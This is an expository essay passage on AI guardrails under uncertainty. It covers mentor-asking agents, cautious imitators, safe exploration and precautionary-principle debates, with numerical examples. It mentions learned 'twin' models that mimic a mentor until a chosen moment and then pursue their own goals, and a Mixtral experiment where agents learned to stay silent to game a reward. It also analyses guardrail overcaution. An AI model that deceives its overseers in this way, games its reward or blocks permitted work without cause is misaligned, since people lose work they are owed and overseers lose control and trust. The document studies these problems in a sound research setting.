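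This is good support for Bengio's expectation, and a tiny prior again weakens the result only logarithmically. But the result is about a posterior average, in which a false theory loses influence as it loses weight, whereas in a maximum over the plausible set the theory keeps its full influence until it leaves the set. The result also covers only what the agent expects from its own behaviour, the same gap as in the merging lemma. It works best for the near future, because the limit grows in proportion to the number of steps ahead. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that confidence in a claim about the whole future, such as "no reward will ever be negative", can grow more slowly than any computable function.

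Ebtekar and Cohen also compare the agent with its mentors. Over the first T steps, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T to the power 2/3, which is about 10,000 of the first million steps, ignoring constants. This comparison misses some overcaution, because an agent can match its mentors perfectly and still avoid a safe action forever if no mentor takes it. They accept that some harmless actions remain unavailable to their agent, including any that require performing better than the mentors can.

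Learning can be faster if the system is free to experiment. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) studied learners whose models give each action a set of possible outcome distributions and value it by the worst one. They compared the learner's total reward with the best worst-case reward it could have secured had it known the correct model. In two standard settings, the shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Appel and Kosoy explain that a good algorithm should either lose little reward or gain information that distinguishes between the models. A guardrail caught in the loop instead gives up the benefit of a safe action and learns nothing about it. Appel and Kosoy's learner can try any action, and no single mistake is ruinous because rewards always lie between 0 and 1.

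In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) considered the harder case in which mistakes can be irreparable and the agent has no mentor, but can either act or abstain. Plaut proved two negative results about the conflict between exploration and safety, and gave an algorithm that learns only when it can guarantee that an error will not be catastrophic. In practice, it learns only on inputs that are not too different from familiar ones.

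An agent can widen this familiar region step by step if similar situations carry similar risks. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the agent starts with a set of states known to be safe and assumes that safety changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. For example, if measurements show that a tank's safety level at 80 degrees is at least 5 units above the required minimum, and safety falls by at most 1 unit per degree, the agent can certify every temperature from 80 to 85 degrees without trying them all. Measurements at 85 degrees may let it go further. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state.

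*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a related method for an agent that learns how its actions change the state of the world. The agent estimates the harm from a plan by assuming the worst next state within its model's margin of error. If that estimate is too high, the agent falls back on a policy already known to be safe.

The assumption about distance breaks the loop by letting observations at 80 degrees count as evidence about 83 degrees. It excludes twins in advance, because a theory that matches every measurement at 80 degrees but predicts an explosion at 83 would require safety to fall faster than the assumption allows. If the tank does explode at 83 degrees, the assumption has excluded the true theory, and the agent will certify that temperature as safe.

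## The view that the system should ask when theories disagree

A mentor can break the same loop without any assumption about distance. On this view, designers keep α low, and when the guardrail would otherwise refuse an action, it defers to the mentor. Bengio and colleagues call a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour "a plausible approach" to limiting overcaution. They cite Cohen and Hutter's agent but do not prove any results about adding a mentor to their own guardrail.

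In the example of the rare feedstock, the guardrail would refer each such run to the plant's engineer. If the engineer goes ahead, the system observes the result and can remove the false theory after roughly 29 runs. A lower α again adds only a few questions. If the engineer never uses the feedstock, the system sees no results from it and keeps the false theory.

Asking can help because the engineer may know things about the feedstock that are not in the system's data. It does not make the feedstock safer, and if the alarming theory is true, one of the engineer's first few runs will probably overheat.

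### An agent that asks when the mentor might do better

Cohen and Hutter's agent normally follows the plan with the best worst-case reward across its top theories. It also keeps a second posterior, over models of how the mentor behaves, and updates it whenever the mentor makes a decision. Before each action, the agent draws one theory of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their posteriors. It then compares three numbers:

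- X is the value of letting the mentor act from now on, if both the drawn theory and the drawn model are true.
- Y is the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan.
- Z is a random positive number, for instance one drawn evenly from the range 0 to 2.

The agent hands over the decision if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero. "Value" here means an average of future rewards, from 0 to 1, that gives more weight to earlier rewards.

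Suppose a plant can use a standard recipe worth 0.4 or the mentor's recipe, which is worth 0.8 under theory A (posterior 0.9) and 0.1 under theory B (posterior 0.1). At β = 0.95 the agent must consider both theories, so the worst case for the mentor's recipe is 0.1 and the agent prefers the standard one. When the agent draws theory A, X is 0.8 and Y is 0.4, so it defers to the mentor if Z is less than 0.4, which happens one time in five. The agent therefore hands over 18 per cent of its decisions (0.9 × 0.2).

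If the mentor's recipe works well, theory A gains weight. Once its posterior passes 0.95, the agent stops considering theory B, adopts the mentor's recipe and has no more reason to ask. If the mentor's recipe works badly, theory A loses weight, and the agent asks less and less and keeps using the standard recipe, having learned to do better than its mentor.

The value of the agent's own policy is in the limit at least as high as the value of the mentor's, with probability 1 (Corollary 6). The probability that the agent hands over a decision tends to zero (Corollary 7). The argument is that if a theory and a mentor model both keep some weight and together imply that the mentor would do clearly better, the agent will keep asking. It will then see enough of the mentor's behaviour for its top theories to predict the results correctly, much as in the merging lemma. At that point, even the worst-case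 value of copying the mentor is close to the true value, so the agent can do as well without asking.

Neither corollary gives a date. Cohen and Hutter explain that general environments can contain traps, mistakes that no later behaviour can repair, and that these rule out finite bounds on lost reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. Any rule for choosing without help fails in one of the two possible worlds.

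Corollary 6 also compares the agent with the mentor from whatever position the agent has reached. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent already in Hell passes this kind of test, because every action there is equally bad. Cohen and Hutter's theorem on precedent addresses part of this objection, since it shows that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the one to cause a new kind of catastrophe.

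The agent can outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter consider a mentor who chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 0.5. Whatever the value of β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. For realistic tasks, they argue only informally that people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain, and that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent could use those patterns.

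### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator that has no reward to pursue. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the mentor gives that action, and it asks the mentor with the remaining probability. How much the models disagree therefore determines how often it asks.

Suppose an operator can continue a process or stop it, and two models of the operator are plausible:

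| | Continue | Stop | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If model 1 is true, the imitator continues on its own 60 per cent of the time and stops on its own 10 per cent of the time. The operator decides in the remaining 30 per cent and stops the process in a tenth of those cases. The process therefore stops with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, compared with 0.1 if the operator had made every decision.

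The same calculation shows in general that if the true model is in the plausible set and the system asks with probability θ, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as under the mentor alone. These factors multiply over a series of decisions, so at θ = 0.3 a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to about 14 times as likely. Frequent questions therefore weaken the safety guarantee as well as taking up the mentor's time.

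A third model that gave each action a probability of 0.5 would raise the probability of asking to 0.4, however little weight it had, as long as it passed the threshold. An implausible model can affect the cautious bound in the same way, but there it causes a refusal instead of a question. Each answer also provides evidence about which model is true. If model 1 is true and the two models start with equal priors, model 2 falls below the threshold after about 23 answers at α = 0.005, or about 81 at α = 10⁻⁸. Because the imitator asks 30 per cent of the time, the 81 questions would be spread over about 270 decisions.

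Cohen and colleagues prove a bound on asking that holds for any environment and any mentor among the candidate models. With N possible actions, and w for the prior of the true model, their Theorem 1 is

expected sum of θ³ over all decisions ≤ N × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The probability of asking must therefore shrink, or the sum would grow without limit, but the number of questions can still be infinite. For example, if θ falls as one over the square root of the number of decisions, the sum of its cubes stays below 3, but the imitator asks about 2,000 questions in its first million decisions and continues to ask occasionally after that.

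The bound is extremely loose compared with the estimate of 23 questions for the two-model example. In that example, w is 0.5, and an accepted failure probability of 1 per cent requires α just below 0.005, which makes the right-hand side about 960 million. Since θ³ cannot exceed 1, the theorem would hold even if the imitator asked about every one of its first 960 million decisions.

If α is a fixed fraction of the prior w, the bound grows with the fourth power of 1/w, so a prior ten times smaller makes the bound 10,000 times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and do not know whether a better proof could remove it.

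They suggest the same remedy as Cohen and Hutter, an initial period in which the mentor makes every decision. If half the weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, the weight of the true model nearly doubles after one decision. The remedy fails if each rival model makes its wrong prediction at a different step, because the true model then gains very little weight from each decision.

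The same weakness affects their theorem that events unlikely under the mentor stay unlikely under the imitator. With the numbers from the two-model example and a run of 1,000 decisions, the theorem gives a limit below 1 only for events whose probability under the mentor is below about 10 to the power −43,000. The direct guarantee is far more useful. While the true model is in the plausible set, the imitator will never take an action by itself that the mentor would never take.

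### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues also ran the imitator on a toy problem, where it asked far less often than the theorem allows. In it, an employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the employee says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² (about half a million) possible models of the employee. A client quits once the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times as well as the client's own.

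The imitator used α = 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 questions per run, with a spread of about 53, and no client quit. Most steps involve no client, so a run contains about 12,300 recommendations, and the employee made about 4 per cent of them. If the prior is even across the models, Theorem 1 allows a total of about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

In one run with such a low α, the leading model after 1,000 steps gave a certain combination of answers for the second client a probability of 0.22. Another model, with only about one four-millionth of the leading model's weight, gave it 0.11. Its weight was still far above α, so the imitator used 0.11 and asked more often.

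The problem suits the method well. Twelve numbers fully describe the employee, who never changes, and every answer gives evidence about some of those numbers. None of the half-million models copies the employee for a year and then does something else.

One reason for the design was to guard against twins of the mentor. Cohen and colleagues announced the work in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, as a way to limit mesa-optimizers, which are learned programs that pursue their own goals. Such a twin could predict the mentor perfectly until a chosen moment and then recommend something that served its own goal. If the imitator also had the true model in its plausible set, the two would disagree at that moment and the imitator would ask the mentor. The mentor's answer would then be evidence against the twin.

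### Restraining a more capable agent

An agent that only imitates its mentor cannot be expected to do better than the mentor. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proposed using such an imitator to restrain an agent that seeks reward. Developers of language models already do something similar. They train the model for reward but penalise it for moving too far, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, from a base model that has learned to predict human text.

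The 2024 paper shows why a base model that averages over its theories of human behaviour is a weak restraint. For any event that has never happened, the average includes a theory that people will behave normally until the event and then single-mindedly pursue reward. If the extra instructions for this change take 20 bits, the theory has about a millionth of the weight of the original theory without the change. After the event, a reward-seeking agent can act exactly as this theory predicts with a total divergence from the base model of about 14, because ln(1,000,000) is 13.8. More training data helps only if it contains the event, and there will always be other simple events that have never happened.

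Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained agents to play a teacher and rewarded them when the student's replies had a positive tone. A silent student counted as neutral and gave the agent half the maximum reward. With a total divergence of 20 allowed per conversation, the agents learned to say nothing, which kept the student silent too. Another language model rated the original model's conversations as better 89 per cent of the time. The agents were too weak to show the full failure the theory predicts, but training did shift a human-like model towards a simple behaviour that people would rarely show.

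The cautious imitator prevents this because, as long as the true model is plausible, it never gives an action a higher probability than the true mentor does. Any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is therefore also within that divergence of the mentor. In the two-model example with model 1 true, a policy of always continuing has a divergence of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, from the imitator and only 0.11 from the operator. When no action fits within the divergence limit, the agent has to stop and, ideally, ask.

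Cohen and colleagues could not test this version because nobody knows a practical way to approximate the cautious imitator. Several separately trained models might stand in for the plausible set, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. They also expect the limit to hold back very capable systems.

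### Guarantees for a finite number of decisions

Another line of work drops Bayesian theories and obtains rates. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that must survive a known number of decisions, T. Each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of survival. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from a mentor's answers.

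They first prove that if the share of decisions on which an agent asks its mentor tends to zero, there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections and makes one of two actions slightly dangerous in each, with an answer in one section giving no information about any other.

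Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million decisions and 1,000 questions. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 of the sections. Each wrong guess carries a risk of at most one in 20,000, and one in 40,000 on average. But about 450,000 wrong guesses together reduce the chance of survival to roughly one in 80,000.

The agent can do better if the mentor's policy comes from a class of policies simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues also assume "local generalization", which means that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Their agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but before acting, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action, and asks the mentor if it finds none. Under these assumptions, as T grows, the share of decisions on which the agent asks and its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor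 both tend to zero.

The 2025 follow-up extends this to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some changes are irreversible. It compares the total reward the agent earns with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so an agent that falls into Hell fails the test. If n numbers describe each situation, both the lost reward and the number of questions grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of decisions that need a question is:

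| Numbers describing a situation | First million decisions | First billion decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

A thermostat might fit the first row. A household robot would need far more than 100 numbers, and at the guaranteed rate it would ask about nearly everything for its whole working life. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They expect starting with recorded data to help, since their agent otherwise has to ask questions across the whole space of situations.

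Their agent must also measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which remains an open problem. The assumption of local generalization carries the same risk as the assumption about distance in safe exploration. For example, the agent may treat a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray like the 3 mm spot it has already asked about. If the danger rises sharply at 3 mm, the agent will not ask when it should unless its description of the spots places them far apart.

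### What asking costs

The most obvious drawback is the demand on the mentor's time. Asking about 4 per cent of decisions is modest for a travel agency, but a system that makes ten decisions a second would need an answer every two and a half seconds on average. Questions also come in bursts, because new situations raise many doubts at once, and this may be when a late answer is most dangerous. Lowering α adds models and therefore leads to more questions.

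In return, the mentor can resolve the deadlock over the cooling pump, where the guardrail blocked both running the pump and stopping it. An engineer acting as the mentor can weigh the two risks and choose the smaller one. The guardrail doesn't protect against a mistake in that decision, so its safety depends entirely on the engineer.

All of these guarantees are relative to the mentor, who can make mistakes. If each of the mentor's decisions carries a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving 1,000 decisions is about 37 per cent, and a system with the same chance fully meets the theorems' standard. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no reliably safe mentor exists. Even a good mentor can add risk if a false theory prompts the system to ask about a plan that was already safe.

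A mentor may also be unable to judge the decision. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never happen to take those actions themselves. Their design avoids this problem by having the mentor choose an action instead of approving the agent's. An engineer who cannot tell whether a complicated new process is safe can still run the old one, but the new process then goes unused even if it is better.

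If a guardrail asks an engineer to approve a plan that nobody understands, the engineer has to guess or refuse, and a refusal leaves the system as overcautious as before.

The system would also repeat some questions indefinitely. In the gas detector example, no number of approved runs can rule out the theory that the detector misses some leaks, so the guardrail will request approval again before every run until someone installs a better detector.

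## The view that unlikely harms should be weighed, not given a veto

At the plant with the gas detector, one theory with about a thousandth of the weight can hold up every run, even if the plant waits for data or asks a mentor. Critics of the veto would count the theory's estimate only in proportion to its weight. Its 0.2 probability of an unrecorded leak would then add 0.0002 to the estimated harm of a run, and the plant would compare the total with what it gains by running.

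Much of the case for this view comes from an older dispute in environmental law about the *precautionary principle*, roughly the idea that regulators should act against a possible serious harm without waiting for proof.

### Refusing can do harm too

The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts this as sensible. The strong version obliges regulators to act on any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the costs. Sunstein adds a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility to keep this version from being absurd. With that threshold, it closely resembles a guardrail with a very low α.

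Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. In one of his cases, a proposal to cut the permitted level of arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, either limit could plausibly cause harm. The stricter limit would cost more than $200 million a year and might save anywhere from five to over a hundred lives a year. But the expense could also close some local water companies and leave people to dig their own wells, in regions where natural arsenic can reach 700 parts per billion.

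A precaution can create a substitute risk, as a ban on nuclear power does if it leads a country to burn more coal. It can also do harm by delaying or giving up a benefit. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but some patients die before a drug that would have helped them is approved.

A guardrail normally estimates the harm from the proposed action but ignores what is lost by refusing, and treats refusal as the absence of an action. It avoids contradicting itself only because it never applies its test to refusals. Similarly, Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems workable because people look at some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they tend to assume that nature is benign. The 2026 guardrail that measures harm relative to abstaining partly widens the range of risks considered.

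A veto cannot easily take account of the harm done by refusing. Kramer and colleagues proposed in 2017 that regulators should count forgone opportunities as harms when they apply the precautionary principle. *Constraints on the Precautionary Principle and the Problem of Uncertainty* (2017) warns that this could be devastating for the principle itself. Almost every refusal by a guardrail gives something up, and under some theory the loss is severe. For example, a blocked experiment might have led to a vaccine. If one such theory is enough for a veto, refusals will be vetoed as easily as actions.

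### A proportionate version of the principle

Some defenders of the precautionary principle take this objection seriously. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel agrees that a fixed threshold of evidence does not answer it, because the contradiction returns whenever a precaution's side effects pass the same threshold. He also does not accept the suggestion that each precaution has its own context, so that doctors who give antibiotics before surgery need only consider infection. Steel sees no justification for ignoring resistant bacteria, which are a foreseeable result of the practice.

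Steel treats the precautionary principle as a template with three blanks: how strong the evidence must be, how serious the harm must be, and what precaution follows. Each way of filling them in gives a version of the principle, and different problems may call for different versions. Two conditions limit the choice. *Consistency* requires that the version used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

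The cooling pump example shows how a higher threshold α can help. Suppose the theory that the tank will overheat if the pump stops has a posterior probability of 0.1, and the theory that a pipe will crack if the pump keeps running has a posterior of 0.001. The remaining probability is on a theory that predicts no harm either way. At α = 0.0005, both theories of harm pass the threshold, so the guardrail blocks both running the pump and stopping it. At α = 0.01, only the overheating theory passes, so the guardrail consistently blocks stopping the pump and allows running it.

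If the two theories had equal posteriors and predicted equally serious harm, no threshold would separate them. Steel accepts that the principle sometimes does not support any action. His example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version of the principle could consistently recommend preemptive war, the principle could not justify the invasion.

This answers the charge of incoherence well, but it weakens the guardrail. The designers reached a consistent rule by raising α twentyfold and dropping the theory of the cracked pipe. If that theory is true, the guarantee no longer holds and the cautious bound may understate the harm. The designers also have to choose the threshold after seeing which theories conflict, which makes it easy to drop an inconvenient one.

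The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends the worst-case rule only for a narrower set of cases, in which nothing is known about the probabilities, the precaution costs very little and is sure to prevent catastrophe, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. A plant that can leave an untested feedstock in storage for almost nothing might meet these conditions. Steel objects that the choice in such cases is so easy that many other rules would lead to the same decision, so we learn little from these cases about what to do when precautions are expensive.

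Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle is an incoherent decision rule because it conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, maintains that Peterson has not proved this. Sunstein's practical objection does not depend on who is right, since a coherent rule can still forbid far too much.

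### Comparing expected harm with benefit

Sunstein's alternative is to weigh the two sides. Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, argues that balancing costs against benefits can provide the basis for a principled approach. Applied to a guardrail, the rule is to allow an action if

benefit > posterior average of harm × loss if the harm occurs.

In the opening example with four theories, the posterior average was about 0.006. Suppose the action brings a benefit of 1. If the harm would be a loss of 100, the expected loss is about 0.6 and the guardrail allows the action. If the harm would be a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is about 6 and the guardrail blocks the action. The guardrail starts blocking the action when the harm reaches a loss of about 173.

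Averaging therefore takes account of the stakes. It has the same effect as comparing the posterior average with a harm tolerance equal to the benefit divided by the loss, which is 0.01 in the first case and 0.001 in the second. It also gives weight to unlikely theories, since Theory 3 has a posterior below 1 per cent but supplies just over half of the average.

A twin theory with a posterior of one in a million adds at most a millionth to the average probability of harm, so by itself it can block an action only if the possible loss is more than a million times the benefit. This is a large improvement on the cautious bound.

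The rule also resolves the deadlock over the pump, because it weighs the possible harm from running the pump against the possible harm from stopping it. With the posteriors above, running the pump has a 0.0003 probability of causing harm, and stopping it has a 0.03 probability. The system keeps the pump running unless a cracked pipe would be more than 100 times as bad as an overheated tank. In that case it stops the pump, even though the cracked-pipe theory has a posterior of only 0.001.

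Weighing unlikely harms still leaves room for special caution about disasters. Sunstein notes that most people would rather accept a sure loss of $20 than a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, though the gamble's average loss is only $19.80. Designers can build in the same aversion by assigning catastrophes a larger loss than a simple count of damage would suggest. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein also accepts a worst-case rule for some potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign probabilities, provided that regulators consider what the precautions will cost.

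### When the unlikely theory is true

The main argument against averaging is the one that motivated the committee of wise people. If theory 3 is true, the action has a 0.3 probability of causing a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 30 for a benefit of 1. In that case, the averaging rule still approves the action, because the average understates the danger about fiftyfold.

The posterior-weighted average can underestimate the probability of harm by a factor of up to 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. The error is this large when the other theories give the harm no probability, because the average is then only the true theory's posterior times its probability of harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, that posterior never falls below δ times the theory's prior. For a prior of 0.25 and a failure probability δ of 5 per cent, this limits the error to a factor of 80. For a prior of one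 in a million and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the limit is 100 million, which is too large to offer practical protection.

A defender of averaging can reply that the veto must be judged by all the actions it blocks. Suppose the guardrail evaluates 10,000 unrelated actions, each with the same four theories and the same accurate posteriors. Each action brings a benefit of 1, and each harm causes a loss of 100. Theory 3 is then true for about 99 of the actions. If the guardrail allows every action, the expected number of harms is about 58, for a total loss of about 5,800 against a total benefit of 10,000. A guardrail that compares loss with benefit in the same way but uses the cautious bound at α = 0.005 blocks every action and gains nothing.

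The calculation supports averaging only if the 10,000 actions are unrelated. They may instead be runs of a single process, with the same theory true of every run. There is then about a 1 per cent chance that theory 3 is true of them all, in which case we should expect 3,000 harms if the runs continue. The expected total is still about 58 harms, but just over half of it now comes from that 1 per cent chance. If the first harms are minor, they will reveal the problem and the plant can be stopped. If the first harm is an explosion that destroys the plant, or something worse, there will be no later runs to offset it.

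The case for averaging depends largely on whether the posteriors are reliable and the losses recoverable. Few methods do better than averaging for frequent decisions with modest losses and good data. Averaging is weakest for a single irreversible decision on which there is little relevant data, which is the case the cautious bound was designed for.

### Both rules in the Scientist AI proposal

The Scientist AI proposal draws on both approaches. In its discussion of Bayesian prediction, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that if two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, the system should average their predictions rather than bet on one. The paper applies this to safety instructions with more than one possible meaning, and suggests that the system could then reject an action that is dangerous under only some of the sufficiently plausible interpretations.

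Averaging can do this only if those interpretations carry enough weight. With a tolerance of 0.05, an interpretation under which the action is certainly harmful is enough for a refusal if its weight is 0.1, but not if its weight is 0.01 and the action is harmless under the others.

The passage on guardrails adds something closer to a veto. Its guardrail raises a warning if the probability of harm crosses a threshold, or if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. The second test would also block the action in the case with a weight of 0.01, if that interpretation counts as reasonable. Neither passage gives a number for "reasonable" or "sufficiently plausible", although the outcome depends heavily on where those limits are set.

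*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* outlines the procedure using another quantity, the probability that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation. This can be stricter than the cautious bound. Suppose there are ten plausible interpretations, and an output has an independent 1 per cent chance of violating each. The average and the maximum are both 0.01, but the chance of violating at least one is about 0.096. With a tolerance of 0.05, only the last measure leads to a refusal.

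The paper also appeals directly to the precautionary principle when it discusses whether to build superintelligent AI, because it considers the possible harm extreme and its likelihood unknown. It concludes that people should evaluate such risks carefully before taking them and avoid experiments that could be catastrophic. The first recommendation is close to the weak version of the principle that Sunstein accepts. The second is stricter the less evidence is needed to say that an experiment "could" be catastrophic.

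### Thresholds that move with the stakes

One compromise keeps the worst-case rule but applies it to a set of theories that depends on the decision. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed an early form of this in *Unreliable Probabilities, Risk Taking, and Decision Making* (1982). They describe a bettor considering several tennis matches. She knows the players in one match well and judges them evenly matched, but she knows nothing about the players in another. She might put each player's chance of winning at one half in both matches, though she has much better grounds for her estimate for the first match.

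Under their rule, the decision maker first discards every probability distribution that falls below a chosen level of reliability. She then picks the option whose lowest expected value under the remaining distributions is highest. Suppose a bet on one player wins 30 or loses 20. For the well-known match, she may be left with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, so the lowest expected value is 2.5 and she takes the bet. For the unknown match, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally reliable, so the lowest expected value is −20 and she declines.

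If posterior weight is the measure of reliability, this is very close to using a plausible set. The main objection is that a distribution just above the chosen level has full influence on the worst case, while one just below has none. In the four-theory example, raising α from 0.0098 to 0.01 excludes theory 3, which has a share of 0.0099, and lowers the cautious bound from 0.3 to 0.02. Gärdenfors and Sahlin let the decision maker set the level according to how much risk she is willing to take, so people with the same evidence can reach opposite decisions.

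Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, connects the level of confidence required in an estimate to the stakes. In his example, a regional governor must decide whether to permit a factory. Experts put the probability that its fumes will reach nearby maize fields at no more than one in 100,000, and the governor approves the project. A second project would grow genetically modified maize on the same site. Its pollen is equally likely to reach the fields, because the same winds would carry it, but the benefits and the possible damage are both a thousand times larger. The governor no longer feels sure enough of the estimate to rely on it.

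Hill restates the problem as a bet on a ball drawn from an urn of a million balls. The governor knows for certain that at most 10,000 of them are red. Advisers estimate that at most ten are red, but they haven't counted.

| | If blue | If red | Expected value with 10,000 red balls | Expected value with 10 red balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bet | +$10 million | −$1,000 million | −$100,000 | about +$9.99 million |
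| Small bet | +$10,000 | −$1 million | −$100 | about +$9,990 |

The small bet is the large one with the stakes divided by a thousand. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount and uses the same probability for both bets must accept both or reject both. The same is true of someone who judges each bet by the worst case over one fixed set of probabilities. Hill thinks it is reasonable to trust the advisers on the small bet but not on the large one, and so to accept only the small one.

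To allow this, Hill represents beliefs as a series of sets of probability distributions, each containing the one before. The person has more confidence in a statement that holds throughout a larger set. Hill's *cautiousness coefficient* is a function that assigns a set to each decision according to its stakes, and the person then applies the worst-case rule to that set. Hill answers critics who might say that this lets preferences distort beliefs by pointing out that the governor has the same beliefs in both decisions and only demands more confidence before relying on them in the second.

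Plausible sets fit this structure well, since lowering α always produces a set that contains the previous one. Suppose designers use α = 0.05 when the possible loss is 10, α = 0.005 when it is 100 and α = 0.00005 when it is 1,000. For the four theories and a benefit of 1, the two approaches compare as follows:

| Loss if harm occurs | Expected loss using the posterior average | Decision | Expected loss using the cautious bound with moving α | Decision |
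|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | allow | 0.2 | allow |
| 100 | 0.6 | allow | 30 | refuse |
| 1,000 | 6 | refuse | 950 | refuse |

The moving threshold confines the strictest caution to serious decisions, so an unlikely theory can't block a trivial decision. It also suits fields where experts already report how confident they are. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) gives an example from climate science. Experts have high confidence that equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C. They have only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. A policymaker whose decision calls for high confidence could rely on the first statement but not the second.

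The biggest difficulty is that evidence short of certainty has the least influence on the most important decisions. In the large bet, the governor acts as if there were 10,000 red balls, although every adviser says there are at most ten. A guardrail that lowers α as the stakes rise will likewise admit the most twins for the most important actions.

Measuring the stakes is also a problem. Hill's main model uses the worst consequence an action could have. If a guardrail considers many theories, almost every action ends in catastrophe under at least one of them, so almost every action would receive the strictest treatment. Hill presents this as only one possible measure, but a measure that leaves out far-fetched catastrophes needs a rule for deciding which ones are far-fetched, and the plausibility threshold was meant to provide that rule.

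The urn example shows a further weakness. A thousand small bets on the same ball equal the large bet, so if the governor judges each one separately, he will accept them all and end up with the gamble he rejected. An AI system that takes thousands of small actions could build up a large risk in the same way if one hidden fault would make them all harmful. To prevent this, the designers would have to set the threshold for the whole series, which would again make it very strict.

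### Ignoring very small probabilities

Weighing can also lead to paralysis if there is no limit on the size of a loss. A twin with a posterior of one in a million adds 1,000 times the benefit to the expected loss if it predicts a harm a billion times larger than the benefit. A simplicity prior gives less weight to theories that take more bits to write, but 10¹⁰⁰ takes only slightly more bits than 100, so predicted losses can grow much faster than the weights shrink. The most extravagant theories then determine the decision. Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an enormous reward in return for your wallet.

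One remedy is to cap the losses, and another is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defends the second in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people who always follow expected value can end up poor or close to death pursuing prizes they will almost certainly never receive. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon had already suggested ignoring probabilities below one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day.

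Drawing the line at one in 10,000 rather than one in a million is hard to justify, and Monton accepts that the choice is partly subjective. A deeper problem is that the result can depend on how one divides up the outcomes, as Petra Kosonen discusses in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022). Suppose a plant has a one in 1,000 chance of exploding and the cut-off is one in 10,000, so the explosion counts. If we split the explosion into separate outcomes according to which of 100 equally reliable valves fails first, each has a probability of one in 100,000. The rule then ignores them all, although the plant is just as dangerous.

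Grouping outcomes by severity can avoid this. The rule then ignores only the very worst outcomes, up to a fixed total probability, however many there are. The size of that total is still arbitrary, and ignored risks add up over time. If a system takes a million actions and ignores an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster each time, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. Kosonen has also shown that people who ignore small probabilities are vulnerable to "money pumps", series of trades that each look acceptable but together are certain to leave them worse off.

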